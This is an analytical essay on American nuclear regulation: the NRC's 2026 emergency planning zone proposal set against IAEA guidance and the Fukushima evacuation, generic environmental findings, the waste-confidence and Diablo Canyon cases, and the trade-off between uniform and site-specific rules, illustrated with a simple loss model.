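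An operator with a small zone still has duties outside it. The operator must analyse hazards at neighbouring facilities that could disrupt its emergency plan. It need not draw a fixed zone for food and water, but it must describe how authorities would keep contaminated food and water from reaching people. It must also show in drills and exercises that its response works.

Water-cooled reactors above 1,000 megawatts could not use the alternative. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC said it had excluded them because large plants already had a working set of rules and their operators had shown no clear interest in changing it. So the exclusion was not based on a finding that the new method would be unsafe for a large reactor, but the agency also had not tested the method on one through a licensing review.

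### The July 2026 proposal

The proposed rule would open the 2023 approach to all reactors. It would also make three changes to the zone itself:

- The radius would generally be between about 2 and 10 miles.
- For a plant with less than 300 megawatts of thermal power, the zone could end at the site boundary without extensive analysis.
- Any applicant could ask for a case-by-case determination.

The NRC (2026) described the proposed zones as "tailored to each facility's design". This is a fair description for large reactors, since a tailored distance could replace a uniform one. For small reactors, the change is partly toward uniformity. A 200-megawatt plant, which now needs an individual decision, could rely on a conclusion the NRC had already reached for its whole class. The requirement would be graded, but it would change abruptly near 300 megawatts. A 299-megawatt plant could end its planning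 zone for prompt measures at its fence, while a 301-megawatt plant would normally start with a radius of 2 miles.

The 1-rem figure would also matter less. The NRC explains that an applicant who shows doses below 1 rem needs no zone, but an applicant with a zone need not show that every accident stays below 1 rem at its edge. Doses above that level would raise the questions of how likely the accident is and whether prompt measures are necessary.

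The proposal would also make the licence depend less on local government. Applicants would no longer submit state and local response plans to the NRC, but would coordinate with those governments and describe that contact. Large plants would no longer have a 50-mile food zone, although their plans would still have to cover contaminated food and water. Operators would stop checking between censuses whether population growth had lengthened evacuation times. The proposal would also drop the preliminary emergency plans submitted early in licensing, because the NRC found little of use in them.

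The operator of an existing plant would need the agreement of state, local and tribal authorities before applying to the NRC to change its zone. A new plant would have no earlier zone to change, so its neighbours would only have to be consulted.

The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. It stems from a May 2025 executive order that told the NRC to overhaul its regulations. In March 2026, officials expected to meet the order's deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 26 February 2027 as the expected date for the final version. The NRC has moved faster on other parts of the overhaul, publishing final rules for contested licensing hearings on 3 November, according to the National Law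 Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

### Two reactors under four sets of rules

The table shows the emergency planning zones that two water-cooled reactors would have under the American rules and under IAEA guidance. One reactor is rated at 3,000 megawatts thermal, typical of the plants now running, and the other at 200.

| | 3,000 megawatts thermal | 200 megawatts thermal |
|---|---|---|
| **1980 rule** | About 10 miles; 50 miles for food and water | Case by case; guidance suggested about 5 miles |
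| **2023 alternative** | Not available, so still about 10 miles | If the operator chooses it, the area that meets both tests, which may end at the site boundary |
| **2026 proposal** | Generally 2 to 10 miles, or case by case | Site boundary, or case by case |
| **IAEA precautionary zone** | 3 to 5 km (1.9 to 3.1 miles) | 0.5 to 3 km (0.3 to 1.9 miles) |
| **IAEA urgent-action zone** | 15 to 30 km (about 9 to 19 miles) | At least 5 km (3 miles), and up to 30 km |

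The NRC describes its proposal as consistent with international standards, but it compares only the precautionary zone. In this inner zone, authorities act before any significant release, mainly to prevent severe injuries from very high doses. A radius of 2 miles falls within the IAEA's range for a large reactor.

The IAEA also recommends an outer zone for urgent protective action, which the NRC's comparison omits. In this zone, authorities prepare to reduce the longer-term risk of cancer. If possible, they should act before a release, based on conditions at the plant, and then use measurements to decide what else is needed. The existing American zone of 10 miles (about 16 km) is near the lower end of the IAEA's range for the outer zone at a large reactor. With a single 2-mile zone, the United States would match the IAEA's inner zone but have no equivalent of the outer one.

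The NRC's proposal requires plans to describe suitable actions both inside and beyond the zone, which brings it closer to the IAEA scheme but still requires less advance planning. Under the IAEA scheme, authorities make arrangements for urgent action in a particular outer area and know in advance which towns it contains. An American plan could meet the proposed requirement by explaining how officials would choose the area during an emergency.

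The difference is clearest for the 200-megawatt reactor. If its zone ended at the fence, the NRC would not need to make findings on whether off-site plans were adequate. Under the IAEA's guidance, the authorities would still prepare for urgent action several kilometres out. That guidance was written largely for conventional reactors, so a developer with good evidence that releases would be small and slow could reasonably argue for shorter distances. But the developer would then be relying on evidence about its own design, and could not also cite the IAEA's distances in support.

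### Old margins and new uncertainties

The NRC first argues for smaller zones on the grounds that the 1978 analysis is outdated. Its researchers have since modelled severe accidents in much greater detail, and the agency concludes that the older work overstated the danger. It cites studies of how large releases would be, how soon they would begin, and how accidents could affect several reactors at once. Chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC announcement that the proposal removes "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism".

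The other argument is that evacuation can itself injure and kill people. Patients may lose access to care, and people displaced for months lose work, routines and the company of neighbours. If officials evacuate an area where the projected dose is low, they may do more harm than the radiation would have. In July 2025 the NRC said it would consider a rule on weighing the two harms, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm*. Under the 2026 proposal, plans would reserve automatic evacuation for places where people could quickly receive dangerous doses. Elsewhere, officials would decide whether to evacuate based on conditions at the time.

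This changes the purpose of the zone more than the NRC acknowledges. The agency says that focusing on acute doses and early injuries is consistent with the historical basis for planning. Early injuries did matter to the task force, but Collins and colleagues stated a wider objective of reducing doses in any accident that could exceed the protective action guides off the site. Those guides begin at a few rem, far below the level at which anyone falls ill from radiation within days. Better models can show that doses at 8 miles would be lower than people thought in 1978, but they cannot determine whether a dose of 3 rem is worth preparing for.

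The NRC reports that for doses below 25 rem, the calculated distance to a given dose can vary by kilometres. For a zone of less than 2 miles, this variation may be as large as the zone. The agency concludes that applicants should not draw the boundary strictly where a model shows 1 rem. The uncertainty also supports adding a margin outside the calculated line. If an operator's model puts the line at 1.5 km and the uncertainty is 3 km, the true 1 rem line could lie beyond a school 4 km away.

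The better conclusion depends on the consequences of each mistake. A zone that is too large costs money for sirens, planning and exercises, and may lead officials to evacuate people who would have been safer at home. One that is too small leaves people without a prepared response if an accident is worse than modeled. The NRC argues that authorities can extend the response outward from a small zone. The 1978 task force also assumed that they could extend it, but starting from a prepared 10-mile zone.

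The Union of Concerned Scientists has argued since 2011 that planning should protect everyone at significant risk in a severe accident, and that the 10-mile limit is arbitrary. This objection would apply more strongly to a 2-mile radius. It does not by itself establish how large a small reactor's zone should be, since a reactor with a twentieth of the fuel has much less radioactive material to release.

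Both sides need a capable regulator. A case-by-case zone is only as good as the review of the operator's source term, and the NRC has been losing reviewers. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. In McGuire's comment on the proposal, even the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, asked the agency to keep guardrails that adequately protect health and the environment.

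### The widening evacuation at Fukushima

Before 2011, Japanese authorities planned for an area 8 to 10 km around a nuclear plant. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March cut off power and cooling at Fukushima Daiichi, and that evening the prefecture ordered people within 2 km to leave. About half an hour later, the national government extended the order to 3 km. It expanded the evacuation zone to 10 km before 6 a.m. the next day, and to 20 km that evening, after an explosion at one of the reactor buildings. In less than a day, the evacuation radius had grown from that of an inner zone to twice the largest radius authorities had planned for.

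Beyond 20 km, wind and rain carried the heaviest contamination northwest, over places such as the village of Iitate, most of which lies more than 30 km from the plant. The government did not tell people there to prepare to leave until 22 April, more than five weeks after the main deposit. A larger circle might have included Iitate, but it would also have included many places that received little contamination. Measurements were a better guide than distance, as the NRC's approach assumes, but officials took weeks to act on them.

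The evacuation itself did great harm. Dozens of patients from a hospital and an associated nursing home less than 5 km from the plant died during the move or soon after. Some spent many hours on buses without adequate care. Fukushima Prefecture has since attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the aftermath of the disaster, including the strain of evacuation and long displacement. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation exposure from the accident.

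These figures support the NRC's concern, but comparing 2,300 deaths with none would overstate it. Some of the dead had fled earthquake and tsunami damage. Evacuation and food controls also lowered radiation doses, which partly explains the absence of visible radiation injury. Many people died after months or years away from home, and their deaths had more to do with decisions about when they could return than with the zone used on the first day.

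The hospital is a harder case for both sides. It was inside the Japanese planning zone, so a large zone did not by itself protect its patients. They needed ambulances, staff who would stay with them, somewhere equipped to receive them, or supplies that would have let them remain indoors. But the hospital was also more than 2 miles from the plant, so a 2-mile zone would not have required anyone to prepare a prompt evacuation for it. The patients would have depended on the kind of improvised move that killed so many of them.

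A smaller zone prevents needless evacuations only if officials are willing to leave people in place beyond it. Officials were unwilling to do this at Fukushima, and the American government advised its citizens to leave an even larger area, within 50 miles of the plant. A regulator that expects the same pressure to evacuate widely in another accident has a reason to prepare hospitals well beyond the area it expects to evacuate, even if the best plan for most of them is not to evacuate.

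The Fukushima accident is weaker evidence about small reactors, because three large cores melted there and a single 200-megawatt reactor holds a small fraction of their radioactive material. The accident is most relevant to the part of the proposal that would let existing large plants shrink their emergency planning zones toward 2 miles.

### Local authorities set the zone in Britain

In Britain, the local authority makes the final decision on the boundary of the inner zone, which the nuclear regulator used to set. Under the Radiation (Emergency Preparedness and Public Information) Regulations 2019, the operator first identifies the hazards that could cause a radiation emergency and assesses the consequences. It then sends the local authority a report recommending a minimum distance for detailed planning.

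The operator's minimum zone reflects its knowledge of the hazard. The council may use its knowledge of the area to extend the zone, for example to avoid dividing a village or to include a care home just outside the line, but it cannot make the zone smaller than the minimum.

This system led to a dispute at Burghfield, AWE's warhead assembly site near Reading. The site has no power reactor. The main concern is an accident that disperses radioactive particles, which people downwind could breathe in, so the first protective measure would be to go indoors. In 2020 West Berkshire Council adopted a new zone based on AWE's recommended minimum radius of 3.16 km. This roughly doubled the old radius and quadrupled the area.

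The 2019 regulations required the assessment to cover a wider range of weather, including conditions that disperse a plume poorly, so the boundary moved even though the site had not become more dangerous. As with milk in 1978, a change in what planners had to consider moved the boundary more than any change in the facility did.

The new boundary took in land where developers hoped to build up to 15,000 homes. They challenged it in the High Court, arguing among other things that the council had not properly examined AWE's figures, and lost in 2021. The council had little ability to check those figures itself. It depended on the operator for the technical minimum and on the nuclear regulator to make sure the operator had done the assessment properly.

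A council that has to run the evacuation has good reason to resist a zone that is too small, and it knows which roads flood and which schools have no buses. It also faces pressure to shrink the zone, because every new estate inside it adds people whom the emergency plan must protect. The British rule prevents the council from drawing the line closer to the plant than AWE's minimum. If that minimum is too cautious, the remedy is a new assessment by AWE, and local residents and builders have to live with the larger zone until then.

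## Questions settled once for all reactors and questions left to each site

The NRC's proposal to let reactors below 300 megawatts end their emergency planning zones at the fence depends on a generic finding, which a regulator makes once for a whole class of facilities. The regulator sets limits on the design and the site, and concludes that the answer is the same for every facility within those limits. If that is right, studying the question again at each site wastes effort.

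Limits set for all reactors can leave out something that matters at a particular site. Suppose a regulator finds that a reactor does little harm to groundwater if it pumps less than a set amount. The harm also depends on the rock under the site, so a reactor could stay within the pumping limit and still dry up a neighbour's well. The regulator could add a limit on the type of rock, but only if someone thinks of it when writing the rule.

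### The 2026 environmental statement for new reactors

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires American federal agencies to study and disclose the environmental effects of a major decision before they make it, but it doesn't forbid harmful decisions. For a new reactor, the NRC prepares an environmental impact statement, separately from its review of the reactor's safety.

In April 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that settles many of the environmental questions in advance. The agency had been using generic findings since 1996 when renewing the licences of existing plants, and had applied them to 63 plants by the time it adopted the rule. Buffa, Karg and colleagues (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Generic Environmental Impact Statement for New Nuclear Reactors*, nonetheless called the rule a "notable departure" from the agency's earlier practice.

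In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026), the agency divides 119 environmental issues into three groups:

- For 100 issues, including land use, noise and the transport of fuel, it found that the effects would be small or beneficial at any reactor within the limits.
- For 17 issues, the applicant and the NRC must study the particular project.
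- For two issues, both about electromagnetic fields and human health, the NRC found the science too uncertain to classify them.

A "small" effect is one that is undetectable or too minor to noticeably alter any important attribute of the affected resource. Each generic finding has its own limits, some on the plant (such as building height, water use and number of employees) and others on the site (such as its area, the size of the river or lake that supplies it, and the population of the surrounding region). For example, the finding on noise applies only if the level is below 65 decibels, according to the National Law Review's *NRC's Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (2026). An applicant whose plant would be louder has to study noise but may still use the other 99 findings.

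The NRC left some issues to be decided project by project for two main reasons. Sometimes another law requires it to consult other bodies about the particular place, as with endangered species and historic sites. In other cases, the agency could not write adequate limits. For example, the harm done by warm or contaminated cooling water depends on how the discharge spreads and what lives in the water, and the NRC found no practical set of numbers that would cover every river and coast.

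A question left out of the generic findings is not always reviewed at each site. Applicants need not submit anything on electromagnetic fields, one of the two unclassified issues, and the NRC will not study the fields at individual plants unless it later decides that the science is good enough.

In the draft rule, the NRC left severe accidents to each project's environmental review. After public comments, it developed limits for them and made a generic finding for reactors within those limits. It also dropped the separate study of design changes that might reduce the harm, reasoning that a reactor within the limits would already have dealt with that. The applicant must still pass the safety review, but the environmental review of a qualifying reactor no longer has to include a new analysis of how a severe accident would affect the surrounding area, although this kind of effect depends most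 on who and what is there.

Any of the 100 findings can be reopened for a particular project if "new and significant information" might change it. For example, an applicant might meet every groundwater limit and then learn from a survey that the aquifer under the site feeds a town's wells in a way the generic analysis did not consider. The applicant would then have to analyse groundwater for that project, but the other findings would stay closed. The NRC must do the same if it learns of the information first.

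An applicant has little reason to look hard for facts that would create more work. The rule therefore requires the applicant to describe how it searched for such facts on each issue, so that reviewers can judge whether the search was serious. The NRC also intends to review all the findings every ten years.

### Nuclear waste and the missing repository

American courts have accepted generic findings for more than forty years, and their conditions for doing so became clearer when one of the findings failed. The Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) concerned a table of figures for the fuel cycle (mining uranium, making fuel and disposing of waste). The NRC told its licensing boards to use the table for every ordinary water-cooled reactor. The NRC assumed that no long-lived waste would escape once it was in a sealed repository, probably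 in a bed of salt several hundred metres underground.

The NRC admitted that water might enter the repository and carry radioactive material out. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that the boards could not consider this uncertainty when deciding whether to license a plant. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's main reason was that the answer did not depend on the plant. Every plant would add waste to a common repository, so repeating the argument in each licensing case would take extra time and might produce inconsistent answers. The NRC had also disclosed the uncertainty and offset it elsewhere in the table by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the repository. The Court added that judges should be most deferential when an agency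 makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

Nobody in the case argued that the harm would be trivial if the assumption proved badly wrong. The Court decided only that the NRC could make the judgement once for all reactors.

The common repository did not open. In 1984 the NRC predicted that one would be available by 2007 to 2009. In 1990 it changed the date to 2025, and in 2010 to "when necessary". Spent fuel meanwhile stayed at the plants, mostly in deep pools of water. This weakened the original case for a generic answer, which was that all the waste was supposed to go to one place. While it stayed at the plants, the answer also depended on the design of each pool and the groundwater beneath it.

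The NRC nevertheless made another generic finding in 2010, that plants could store spent fuel safely for sixty years after their licences expired, instead of thirty. Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups challenged the finding before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against national agencies. They wanted a separate study of each site, but the court refused to require one in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). It held that a general analysis could cover risks "essentially common to all plants", particularly where the agency used cautious assumptions and people could still raise local differences when a plant sought its licence.

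However, the court struck the finding down because the analysis was too thin. It identified three gaps:

- The NRC had not examined what would happen if no repository ever opened.
- It had inferred that future leaks from the pools would be harmless because past leaks had done little harm.
- It had estimated how likely a fire in a pool was, but not what a fire would do.

The court said the NRC had to rule out the possibility that past leaks were harmless because of luck or conditions at those sites. If several pools have leaked into thick clay without contaminating a well, that is little evidence that a leak from a pool above sand and a shallow aquifer would be harmless. The same reasoning applies to every generic finding, because a record from some members of a class supports a conclusion about the rest only if someone has checked that they are alike in the relevant ways.

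The court rejected both sides' positions on fires. The NRC had to study the consequences of a fire unless the probability was effectively zero. But it did not have to write a full impact statement just because a fire was possible, since it might still find the risk insignificant after weighing probability and harm together.

The NRC then stopped all licensing activities that relied on the rejected rule, according to its *Waste Confidence* page. The error in the rule affected applications across the country, whereas an error in one plant's assessment would have delayed only that plant. The agency replaced the analysis in 2014, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the new version.

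### Earthquakes and the Diablo Canyon emergency plan

A dispute over the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California tested how far a general answer could override an unusual local fact. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued the plant's construction permits in 1968 and 1970, assuming that the nearest significant fault was 18 to 20 miles away. Companies exploring for oil then found the Hosgri Fault within three miles of the site. The regulators reviewed at length whether the plant could withstand an earthquake, but not whether its emergency plan would work after one.

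In 1981, in a case about San Onofre, another Californian plant, the NRC had decided that its rules did not require emergency plans to allow for earthquakes. It asked for comments on whether Diablo Canyon should be treated differently, and in 1984 it kept to its position. The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and other residents argued that the law entitled them to a hearing on the subject. A panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled against them in December 1984, and the full court reheard the point and did the same, by five votes to four, in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1986).

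The majority, in an opinion by Judge Robert Bork, first considered an earthquake that caused an accident. The engineers had designed the plant for a magnitude of 7.5, the strongest earthquake they ever expected there, so the court treated this risk as zero. What remained was an earthquake that happened to coincide with an unrelated accident. Bork put the chance of an earthquake of any size in the area at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance of a serious accident at 1 in 100,000 per year. Over a 40-year operating life, the chance of both in the same year is:

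40 × 1/50 × 1/100,000 = 1/125,000

The chance of both in the same week is about 1 in 6.5 million. Bork put the chance of an earthquake strong enough to be more likely to disrupt a response at no more than 1 in 275 per year. For an earthquake of that strength, the chance of both in the same week is about 1 in 36 million. Dense fog occurred at the site about 88 times a year, so the court thought it rational for the NRC to consider fog and ignore earthquakes.

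Judge Patricia Wald, writing for the four dissenters, objected that emergency planning assumes an accident, so the relevant figure is the chance of an earthquake alone. She argued that by multiplying this figure by the small chance of an accident, the majority could make any complication look negligible, including fog. She quoted NRC commissioner James Asselstine, who had written that the agency's probability arguments were really arguments against having any emergency plan.

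Wald was right about the arithmetic, but her correction does not by itself settle the case. If an accident has already happened, the chance of an unrelated earthquake in the same week is about 1 in 2,600 at Bork's rate for earthquakes of any size, and about 1 in 14,000 for stronger ones, so a planner could reasonably spend the time on fog instead.

The weaker part of the majority's reasoning is its assumption that the chance of an earthquake causing an accident was zero. Wald pointed out that the NRC could not rely on the plant's design to rule out earthquakes as a cause, because an emergency plan exists to prepare for a failure of the design. The plant's history supported her argument. In November 1981 the NRC suspended the plant's first operating licence, which allowed only low-power tests, after investigators found design errors. Engineers and other professionals then spent more than two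 million hours on reanalysis and modifications.

If an earthquake can cause the accident, the two events are not independent, and they are much more likely to happen together. Suppose that one in every thousand of the stronger earthquakes caused a release. The chance of this happening over 40 years would be about 1 in 6,900, roughly 5,000 times the chance of the two events independently falling in the same week. At Fukushima, the same earthquake and tsunami disabled the reactors and damaged the surrounding region.

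The NRC also argued that a flexible plan would help in an earthquake nobody had specifically planned for. Diablo Canyon's plan provided for radios if the telephones failed, and for helicopters, boats and overland vehicles if the roads became unusable. This is a good argument for some kinds of damage, but a planner who has considered only fog has had no reason to ask whether the bridges, reception centres and hospitals in the plan would survive an earthquake.

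The NRC did consider the rare hazard of volcanic eruptions in planning for the Trojan plant in Oregon, because Mount St. Helens had erupted in 1980 and scientists expected more activity. Its general position therefore left room for local exceptions, but it declined to make one for a plant three miles from an active fault.

### Extreme events after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require the same type of preparation at every American nuclear plant. According to Morgan Lewis' *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), the NRC ordered licensees to prepare strategies for events worse than their plants were designed to handle, and to install instruments that measure the water level in spent fuel pools. The strategies use equipment such as portable pumps and generators, which can keep fuel cool when the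 plant's own systems fail. The NRC turned these orders into a general rule in *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019).

There is a good case for a uniform duty here. A flood, an earthquake or a storm can cut off a plant's power, and in each case the staff need another way to pump water. If every plant must have the equipment, regulators don't have to predict which disaster will strike which plant.

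But the equipment must also survive the disaster, and whether it can depends on the site. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told operators to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards using current information. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* reported that roughly two-thirds of American plants faced flood hazards beyond those they were designed to handle. In 2016 the NRC's staff proposed that operators account for the reassessed hazards in their strategies.

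The commissioners removed this requirement by a vote of 3 to 2 in January 2019, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events*. A plant might, for example, be designed for a flood of 3 metres and keep its portable pumps on a platform 4 metres high, while the new flood estimate is 5 metres. The staff's draft would have required the operator to plan for the higher flood, but the final rule would let it leave the pumps where they were unless the NRC intervened at that plant.

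The majority argued that the NRC should deal with local hazards through its existing site-specific processes, by deciding for each reactor whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. In its instructions to staff, the NRC noted that much of the reassessment was already complete. Commissioner Stephen Burns, who dissented with Jeff Baran, wrote that the change would "significantly weaken" the agency's most enduring response to Fukushima, as quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*.

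Both versions allowed for local differences, but the draft required every operator to respond to its own hazards, while the final rule left the NRC to make a case against each plant whose hazards had grown. The final approach avoids expensive changes where the new estimate makes no practical difference. It also means that the pumps stay on the platform if the agency is slow or short of staff.

### Exemptions and approved alternatives

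When a uniform rule does not fit a plant, the operator can ask for an exemption. The NRC has criticised regulating by exemption because the public has little opportunity to comment and applicants cannot easily predict the result. In a 1978 policy statement, the agency listed a more predictable licensing process and public participation in important issues among the advantages of settling questions through general rules.

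If the NRC keeps granting the same exemption, its rule may be treating two different classes of reactor as one. The agency can then write a separate requirement for the exempted class, as it did in 2023 with its alternative emergency preparedness rules for small and novel reactors. The public can comment on that requirement before it takes effect, and later applicants know what they will have to show.

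The NRC's July 2026 proposal would also let operators depart from more of its technical standards without an exemption. Under an existing procedure, operators may use an alternative to some of the rules on codes and standards if they show either that the alternative is acceptably safe or that compliance would cause hardship without a compensating gain in quality or safety. The proposal would extend this procedure to all the requirements in that part of the regulations. It would also explicitly allow designers to deviate from the NRC's general design criteria, the basic principles for a reactor's safety systems.

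Known tests make the outcome easier to predict, but they do less for public participation. People could comment on the tests when the rule was proposed, but the NRC would decide later whether a particular operator met them.

### Standard operating programmes for factory-built reactors

Mass production is a stronger reason to settle questions once. A company that wants to build reactors in a factory can apply for a manufacturing licence, but whoever wants to run one at a particular site needs further permission. The 2026 proposal would also let the manufacturer submit operating programmes, which are the standing arrangements for matters such as training and maintenance. Once the NRC had approved them, an applicant at a site could adopt them, write its own, or combine the two.

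If thirty sites use the same pump, reviewing its inspection schedule thirty times is unlikely to find much that the first review missed. A fire programme is harder to standardise because it may depend on the local fire brigade arriving within ten minutes, and at a remote mine the nearest brigade may be two hours away. The manufacturer could make a ten-minute response a condition of using the programme, as the NRC did with its limits on noise and water. The site applicant would then have to meet the condition or write its own programme.

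Under the proposal, manufacturing licences would run for 40 years and be renewable for another 40. Early site permits, with which the NRC approves a site before anyone has applied to build there, would no longer expire. This suits a developer who needs certainty, but the Hosgri Fault was discovered only after regulators had approved construction at Diablo Canyon. Permanent permits need a reliable way to reopen a question when someone learns something new about the site.

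The executive order behind the proposal requires the NRC to set stringent thresholds for demanding changes to a reactor's design during construction. The thresholds are meant to limit frequent changes, which can make a project ruinously expensive, but they also make it more important to get the first review right.

### Who can still object

When a question becomes generic, people who live near a future plant are the most likely to lose out. In a contested case, the NRC's licensing board holds a hearing where opponents can present evidence and challenge the applicant's. Under the 2026 environmental rule, opponents cannot dispute any of the 100 generic findings at that hearing unless the NRC's commissioners grant a waiver, while the applicant may choose whether to rely on the findings.

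A new rule can also narrow the hearing indirectly. In the Diablo Canyon case, the D.C. Circuit explained that the right to a hearing covers only matters that the NRC's rules make relevant to the licence. Once the NRC read its emergency rule as excluding earthquakes, the residents had no right to a hearing about them.

Defenders of generic findings reply that anyone can comment on the rule, including people who could never afford to take part in a long hearing. They add that one well-prepared organisation can win a change that protects every town. The NRC does respond to comments, although its best-known response in the 2026 rule was to treat severe accidents as a generic issue, which reduced the study required at each site.

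Residents keep some rights over the individual project too. They normally have at least 45 days to comment on its draft environmental statement. They can also argue that the plant falls outside the limits, or send the NRC new information about the site. The NRC decides whether that information is significant.

The main difficulty is that the NRC asks for comments on a national rule before most of the people who will live near a new reactor know that anyone will build one there. They have no reason to read the rule, and nobody has yet surveyed the site. If they discover a problem later, they can petition the NRC to change the rule, but this can be slow. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues final rule on Fukushima lessons* reported that the 2019 rule resolved five petitions submitted in July 2011.

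A problem confined to a few places may also carry little weight in a national rulemaking. While the Diablo Canyon case was before the courts, the NRC was considering an amendment to its emergency planning rules concerning earthquakes. In October 1986 it decided that no amendment was necessary, partly because the effect of earthquakes on emergency planning was not a significant enough concern "for large portions of the nation", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 88 Earthquakes and Emergency Planning*. The residents of San Luis Obispo lost at the hearing because a general interpretation covered their plant, and they lost in the rulemaking partly because too few other places shared their problem.

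Commenting on a rule is a fair substitute for a hearing when residents have no special knowledge of the question, as with waste bound for a distant repository. When the answer depends on local conditions, such as a geological fault, an aquifer or a single road out of town, commenting is a poor substitute, and residents need a realistic way to get the rule waived by presenting evidence of a local fact that the generic analysis left out.

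## Arguments for uniform requirements

Critics have long complained that uniform rules ignore local facts. In 1872 the chief inspector of Britain's Alkali Inspectorate, which policed fumes from chemical works, asked why a manufacturer in a deserted area should be treated like one on a crowded street. Morag-Levine (2024) recounts in *Uniform and Locally Tailored Emissions Standards* that British regulators let the required controls vary with local conditions and wanted proof of harm before they acted. German regulators required the best available technology at every similar plant, without waiting for proof.

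The German position suits rare accidents better than it might seem to. Officials can measure the air around an ethanol plant to decide whether it needs a scrubber, but proof that a particular plant will have a catastrophe usually comes too late. Tailored requirements for preventing catastrophes therefore depend on predictions, which cost money and may be wrong. Defenders of uniform rules also argue that such rules protect all neighbours equally, leave less room for bargaining, are easier to enforce and help operators learn from one another.

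### The cost of deciding

A uniform rule, like a generic finding, lets the regulator avoid repeating the same work for each facility. How useful this is depends on how many facilities the rule covers and how often it sets the wrong requirement for them.

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) illustrates the choice between uniform and tailored requirements with the American rule that airline pilots must stop flying at 60. A regulator could keep that rule, bar any pilot who poses an "unreasonable risk", or publish tables that combine factors such as age, experience, eyesight and blood pressure. Everyone understands the age limit, but it grounds some safe pilots and may let some unsafe younger ones fly. The "unreasonable risk" test is closer to the aim of keeping unsafe pilots from flying, but two examiners may apply it differently to the same pilot. The tables might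 sort pilots accurately, though they would take a great deal of work.

Diver judges a rule's wording by its transparency (the words have a settled meaning), accessibility (people can apply the rule without much effort) and congruence (the results match the purpose). Improving one often makes another worse. The best wording depends on how fully people comply, how many cases the rule gets wrong, and what it costs to write and apply.

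Uniform rules can also cost less when they cover many facilities. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a law whose content officials settle before people act, and a standard as one whose content they settle afterwards. Suppose a regulator can either spend $4 million on research to write a rule that then costs almost nothing to apply, or use a standard and spend $100,000 assessing each facility. The rule is cheaper if it covers more than 40 facilities. This argument for uniform rules is therefore strong for thousands of similar chemical sites but weak for a dozen unusual reactors.

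Kaplow treated when a rule's content is settled and how complex the rule is as separate choices. Diver's tables are complicated, but the regulator settles them in advance. A detailed graded rule can likewise account for many differences between plants without a separate judgement on each plant.

Diver warned that petitions for waivers may consume much of the effort that a simple rule was meant to save. Krier (1995) went further in *On the Topology of Uniform Environmental Standards in a Federal System*. He noted that the US government already varied its air pollution deadlines and granted waivers to reflect local costs, and concluded that it must have had much of the information it needed to set different standards.

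This conclusion is less convincing for safety rules. Operators apply for waivers when a rule is too strict for their plant, so the regulator learns about those cases. An operator whose plant is next to a hospital is unlikely to petition for a stricter rule. Waivers can therefore reduce needless expense but leave in place rules that are too lenient, which are more dangerous.

In *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*, Latin (1985) argues that it is unfair to compare an existing uniform rule with perfect tailoring, because officials who assess each plant also make mistakes.

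### A simple model of the choice

A small model can include those mistakes. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real industry.

Suppose each facility has a best level of stringency, below which it is too dangerous and above which further precautions cost more than they are worth. Suppose also that the loss from setting a different level is k times the square of the difference. If the best levels vary between facilities with variance V, a uniform rule set at their average causes an average loss of kV per facility.

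A regulator who assesses each facility may lean in one direction, towards rules that are too lax or too strict. Call the average size of this lean the bias, B. The regulator's errors also scatter around that average, with variance E. If each assessment costs c, the average loss is:

k(E + B²) + c

Tailoring is better when V is greater than E + B² + c/k. The table uses k = 1, V = 9, E = 4 and c = 3.

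| Approach | Calculation | Average loss per facility |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule | 9 | 9 |
| Tailored requirements, bias of 1 | 4 + 1 + 3 | 8 |
| Tailored requirements, bias of 2 | 4 + 4 + 3 | 11 |
| Graded rule with two classes, variance of 3 within each | 3 | 3 |

Tailored requirements do slightly better than uniform ones if the bias is 1, and worse if it is 2. Because the bias is squared, even a moderate bias can cancel the benefit of knowing each plant better.

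The graded rule does best here because most of the variation lies between the two classes. Even if the regulator made no mistakes, tailored requirements would only match it, since the assessments alone cost 3. Krier similarly argued that just one degree of differentiation in air pollution rules would probably save a great deal. But the regulator has to find a good dividing line. If the classes reduced the variance only to 8.5, the graded rule would do worse than tailored requirements with a bias of 1.

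The model also assumes that the regulator sets the uniform rule exactly at the average. If political pressure moved that rule by 2 as well, the loss would be 13, compared with 11 under equally biased tailoring. The argument from bias therefore favours uniform rules only if officials resist pressure better when writing a general rule than when judging a single plant. The model also omits factors such as the cost of writing the rule, changes at a plant over time and operators who stay just under a threshold to avoid stricter duties.

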